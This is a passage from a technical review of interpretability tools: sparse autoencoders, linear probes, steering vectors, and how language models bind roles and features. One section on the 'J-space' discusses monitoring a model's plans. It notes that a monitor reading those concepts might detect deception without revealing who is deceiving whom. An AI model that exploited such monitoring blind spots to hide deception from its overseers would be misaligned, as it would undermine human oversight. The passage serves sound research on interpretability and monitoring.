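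z = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Avᵢ)

Here aᵢ is 1 if concept i is in x, and bᵢ is 1 if it is in y. The matrix A sends each direction vᵢ to a new direction, Avᵢ, that is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. The vector z is therefore a sparse sum over 2m directions, about two of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder receives only z, and nothing in its training connects vᵢ with Avᵢ. Both are active with a probability of only 1/m², so a good dictionary has a separate entry for each. Lists of three items would produce 3m entries, and trees would produce an entry for each concept at every position.

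Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies echo features. Each copy is accurate, since "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" are different facts. But the dictionary does not show that both are about dogs, or that the matrix relating them also relates "cat as agent" to "cat as patient". They therefore suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many entries to their counterparts. To be evidence of a shared relationship, the matrix must also work on pairs left out of the fit, because in 4,096 dimensions some matrix will map any 4,096 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any 4,096 other vectors.

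Real dictionaries contain entries that look like copies. An early Anthropic dictionary had separate entries for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general entry for English prepositions. However, such entries can arise without binding. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how larger dictionaries split an entry into more selective versions. In a related effect called absorption, a general entry stops responding where a more specific one responds instead, so an entry for numbers may not respond to dates once the dictionary has an entry for dates. Autoencoders also cover circles and curves with many overlapping entries.

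Zhang and McCoy's sentences should make copies easy to find, because each of the 77 occupations can be the subject or the object. In three language models, autoencoders trained without labels scored 94 to 98% on matching word-role pairs. But this score cannot show whether a dictionary contains copies. An entry that responds to "linguist" in either role would score over 99% on "linguist as subject", because the score compares sentences that contain that pair with sentences that don't, and few of the latter mention a linguist.

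### Undiscovered combinations

Codes that multiply vectors could produce far more directions. Suppose a network forms the tensor product of x and y and then shortens it with a linear map π. Multiplying out the sums gives

π(x ⊗ y) = Σ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢ ⊗ vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of concepts. There are now m² possible directions, or 784 million for 28,000 concepts. Most of them would be very rare. If two concepts each occur once in 10,000 tokens and are independent, they occur together once in 100 million. The sample of 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to look for dead features would probably not contain a single example.

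Wattenberg and Viégas call features that such methods cannot find "dark matter". Their example is "inspiring architecture", which may be too rare to have its own entry in a dictionary, even if "inspiring" and "architecture" each have one. The dictionary would then include only the common combinations, although the network forms common and rare ones in the same way. Such methods could also miss binding ID vectors, for a different reason. These vectors only have to differ from each other within one prompt, so their directions may change from one text to the next.

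A dictionary entry for a combination may come from the autoencoder's training rather than from any binding in the network. If "red" and "triangle" often occur together, the sparsity penalty favours a single entry for "red triangle" over separate entries for each, just as it favoured an extra entry for French questions. *PolySAE* (2026) describes the opposite problem with the word "Starbucks". A standard autoencoder can give the company its own entry, which hides its parts, or use entries for "star" and "coffee", which would look the same in a text that merely mentions both. *PolySAE* adds terms for interactions between features to the decoder, so that it can represent both the parts and their combination.

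#### New combinations in plain sums

Autoencoders can fail on new combinations even if the network only adds features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activation vectors by adding known features in superposition. In the simplest version, the training data paired feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, and the test data paired feature 1 with feature 3. The autoencoders failed on the new pair. Linear probes that were perfect on the training pairs could also fail on it, because a different feature now caused the interference.

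To find out why, the researchers kept each autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for every input. This did not close the gap. The same algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true feature directions, so the main fault was in the learned directions. A dictionary's failure on a new combination is therefore poor evidence that the network binds features by multiplication. The researchers also tested a real model, Gemma 2 2B, where searching separately for each input with a learned dictionary outperformed a standard type of autoencoder on all eight classification datasets.

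#### What happens to a shovel when it is yellow

If activations were simple sums of features, describing an object in more detail should activate more entries and switch off few. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the entries active at a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They tested 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the entries active at the noun without them. On artificial sums of known features, by contrast, sufficiently wide autoencoders largely kept the entries for two features that occurred together.

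Many of the missing entries had not been suppressed. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer, and for most of these the encoder's reading at the noun was now close to zero, not strongly negative as it would be under suppression. Absorption, in which an entry for yellow tools might replace one for tools in general, could explain part of the loss, but autoencoders designed to reduce absorption lost entries at similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference could account for losses this large.

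Some of the change may be appropriate. The vector at "shovel" can encode the previous token, which changes from "a" to "yellow", and the noun's position, which moves one place to the right. Entries for the old token and position should switch off. The experiment shows that the set of active entries does not behave like a list of the shovel's properties, but the experiment does not identify a binding mechanism.

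### Predicting and controlling

Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the gap between prediction and control with a layer that copies information from the previous token:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Suppose v is the direction for toxic content before this layer. After the layer, v indicates that the current token is toxic, and Av indicates that the previous token was. Two accurate probes can then find different directions, depending on their training data. A probe trained on many positions may find v + Av. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt may find Av alone if that token is usually a harmless function word.

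Now suppose that later layers determine the toxicity of the next word from 3(x · v) + (x · Av), so that the current token matters more. Adding a vector of length one along Av changes this value by 1, while adding one along 3v + Av changes it by √10, or about 3.2. The second probe may therefore predict toxicity perfectly even though adding a vector along its direction has less than a third of the possible effect.

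The gap can also arise without any copies. A good probe gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even if the property affects them. If texts with and without a property differ on average by 1 in each of two independent coordinates, and the variance within each group is 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second, the best linear probe is proportional to (1, 1/9). A steering vector in that direction changes the second coordinate only 1/9 as much as the first, although the difference between the groups' averages is (1, 1).

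Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote the difference between the group averages as Δμ and the variation within groups as a matrix Σ, and built a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ gives a direction that accounts for the noise, and a very large λ gives the mean difference Δμ. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength so that each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

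In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes ranked a text with the property above one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. But a direction that was nearly optimal for detecting truthfulness had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's answers. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

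However, the mean difference does not always steer better than a probe, so neither is a safe default. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as to answer in both plain text and JSON. The mean difference separated the cases best, but it scored only 0.156 for steering and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530.

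A steering vector that works also need not be the direction the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) found that steering vectors worked almost as well after perpendicular changes were added to them. To a linear approximation, adding a small vector w changes the output by g · w, where g is the gradient of the output. Adding any u with g · u = 0 then has no further effect, and in 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent directions for u. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine which of these vectors corresponds to the concept.

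### Roles in the J-space

Anthropic researchers reported in July 2026 that a small part of the residual stream holds concepts a model can put into words. This part, called the J-space, is the portion of an activation vector that a few token directions from the J-lens can reproduce. It accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping concepts in it strongly affects the output. Reading it could help monitor a model's plans before the model acts. But a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and the researchers left open whether the J-space distinguishes the two.

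Dawlah and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with harmless sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. They varied who was the agent, who came first, and the grammatical construction, so that word order alone did not reveal the role. Linear probes then had to read the role of a given person from the vector at the end of the sentence. The researchers built the J-space part from up to 16 token directions and compared it with a random subspace of the same size:

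| Part of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Removing the J-space therefore removed almost no information about roles, and the J-space contained slightly less of this information than a random subspace did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the random subspace was the same for every sentence, while the method chose new token directions for each sentence. This may make it harder for a single probe to decode roles from the J-space. More flexible probes did not change the ranking.

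#### New pairs of nouns

These figures are for noun pairs the probe had already seen. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28% for the full stream and 32% for the J-space. Scores this far below 50% mean that the probe systematically reversed the roles. The reversal affected every part of the vector, including parts where the probe could read familiar pairs almost perfectly, so the researchers attribute it to the design of the probing test, not to the J-space.

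They point instead to the noun's own token, where probes transferred to new pairs with 59 to 64% accuracy from the full stream, compared with 51 to 52% from the J-space. They conclude that the full stream contains a general role direction, but the evidence is thin. In Qwen, the random subspace reached 71%, well above the full stream that contains it. The near-perfect scores on familiar pairs could also come from a separate direction for each pair. McCoy and colleagues' reconstructions of lists and sentences with withheld nouns are stronger evidence for a general code.

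#### Editing and removing the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change roles by adding a direction for "the doctor is the agent". In Gemma-3-12B, this made the model more likely to name the doctor as the agent, and reversing the direction made it less likely. But they were looking for a change in how strongly the model distinguished sentences in which the doctor acted from those in which the doctor was acted on. The role direction changed this no more than an equally strong direction for a person who was not in the sentence.

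This negative result is inconclusive because the edits failed a strength check. Swapping two nouns in the J-space should have raised the probability of the other noun by at least 0.05, but it raised it by only 0.0001 to 0.0048 in the three models. The edits may have been too weak to affect binding.

Removing the J-space had a clearer effect in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Deleting the J-space's ten most active directions at the noun lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. The model could still tell which person matched a professional description, and removing a random subspace did little harm. The result held for three versions of the lens. So a subspace can matter for working out roles even if a linear probe cannot read the roles from it.

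Dawlah and colleagues found no damage specific to binding in the other two models. But in Gemma-3-12B, the deficit at the noun was almost the same size (0.273, compared with 0.275). They set this result aside because accuracy on the comparison task also fell and the two tasks were not equally difficult to begin with, so this case is better described as unresolved. The cause of the result in Gemma-3-27B-IT is also unclear, because that model was the only instruction-tuned one of the three and was larger than the other Gemma model.

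The readout results matter most for monitoring. A monitor that lists the concepts in the J-space could show that a model is representing deception without showing who is deceiving whom, even though that information is available elsewhere in the same vector.

### One direction with four effects

A steering vector can have different effects at different strengths, although researchers usually assume that adding more of it produces more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector and four strengths such that adding the vector at each strength steered a language model towards a different task, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third.

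These results conflict with both of Olah's tenets, addition and scaling, if one treats every effective steering vector as a feature. It is easy to see how a non-linear network can break these rules. Let s be the strength along some direction, and let three neurons compute

ReLU(s − 1) − 2ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

The result is zero up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, and is zero again from s = 3 on. A network with several such groups of neurons could respond differently to different strengths of the same direction. The onion code in small recurrent networks also uses strength to distinguish meanings, but those networks learned it from their task.

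One objection is that vectors found by optimisation are unnatural. Gradient descent may exploit quirks of the network that never matter when it processes ordinary text, whereas differences between average activations and entries in an autoencoder's dictionary at least come from real activations. Hewitt replies that there is no clear reason to consider vectors derived from activations more natural, because averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and optimised vectors often steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that a good definition of naturalness might exclude the counterexamples, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to provide one.

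The objection has some force as a defence of the linear representation hypothesis, which describes how a network stores what it has read. A network could store features as sums and still react strangely to vectors it would never produce. The objection is weaker as a defence of steering, because the network did not produce the steered activation by itself either. Hewitt does not deny that some directions behave linearly, but argues that researchers should test each intervention thoroughly instead of assuming it will behave that way.

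#### Adding the effects of ordinary features

For features already active in a text, addition works much better. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active dictionary entries at one token and removed various subsets of them from the activation vector. They then tried to predict the effect of each new subset on the output. The simplest model added up the effects of single entries, and a second model also included a term for every pair:

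effect(S) ≈ c + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ

The sums run over the entries and pairs in the subset S that remains. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the simple model ranked the subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pairs raised this to 0.996. The results also depended on the dictionary directions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, summing single effects left about 2% of the variance unexplained with those directions, compared with 12% after the researchers rotated the 16 contributions into other directions within the same subspace.

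Addition was much less accurate for steering vectors that combined entries for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.587 with single effects and 0.779 with pairs. The size of an intervention may be part of the reason, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. In the removal experiments, halving the contributions instead of deleting them brought the effects closer to a simple sum in eight of nine cases. Addition that predicts the effects of small edits well may therefore be inaccurate for strong steering.

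### When steering is reliable

A steering vector can work on average and still have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for warning signs of this in the data used to compute the vectors. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each dataset, the steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not.

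Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If the differences all have length one and an average pairwise cosine of c, the average of many of them has length about √c, which is also their average cosine with the steering vector. This cosine is 0.9 when c = 0.81, so the vector fits most examples, but only 0.2 when c = 0.04, so it fits hardly any. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction.

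Averages can fail to capture a relation even if every example is clear. In the earlier example, a network stores the colours of two objects as x = av₁ + bv₂, where a and b are 1 for red and 0 for blue. The objects match when (a, b) is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and differ when it is (0, 1) or (1, 0). Both groups average ½v₁ + ½v₂, so the difference between their averages is zero. Changing the second object's colour to match the first requires adding v₂ when (a, b) is (1, 0) and subtracting it when (a, b) is (0, 1). No fixed vector can make the objects match in both cases, even though the activations contain both colours. If the network has computed "same colour" along a separate direction, steering along that direction may work, but it might change the model's output without changing either colour.

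Braun suspects that many steering failures occur because a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Vectors trained on seven kinds of prompt pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed or fail on the same datasets. This agrees with Venkatesh and Kurapath's finding that many vectors can have the same effect.

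Steering can also be less effective when the model firmly prefers an answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. The share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among answers that the models rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points among those that they repeated consistently.

### What each tool can still show

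A linear probe is still good evidence that a property can be read from a given layer on inputs like those in the test. To support a claim about a general role, the probe also has to work for fillers it was not trained on in that role, and the probes of Dawlah and colleagues did poorly on these. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention strong enough to change the output in a case with a known answer.

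An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can show that a pattern recurs in the activations, and removing the entry can show whether that pattern affects the output. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that the activations lack a pattern. On a set of ordinary photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that a linear classifier trained on the original activations scored 0.998 out of 1 at identifying classes. The best combinations of autoencoder features scored 0.897 for one type of autoencoder and 0.752 for another. The classifier had more help from labels, but its score shows that the activations contained the information. Dictionaries are also most trustworthy on text similar to their training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet, and finds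 that real autoencoders meet them on their training data but increasingly fail to on less similar datasets.

Steering vectors are useful for control when tests cover the prompts, strengths and combinations that people will use. The tests also need to compare each steering vector with a random vector that has the same side effects. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, such random vectors, though unrelated to the concept, also raised the share of uncertain errors that became "I don't know" by up to 9 percentage points.
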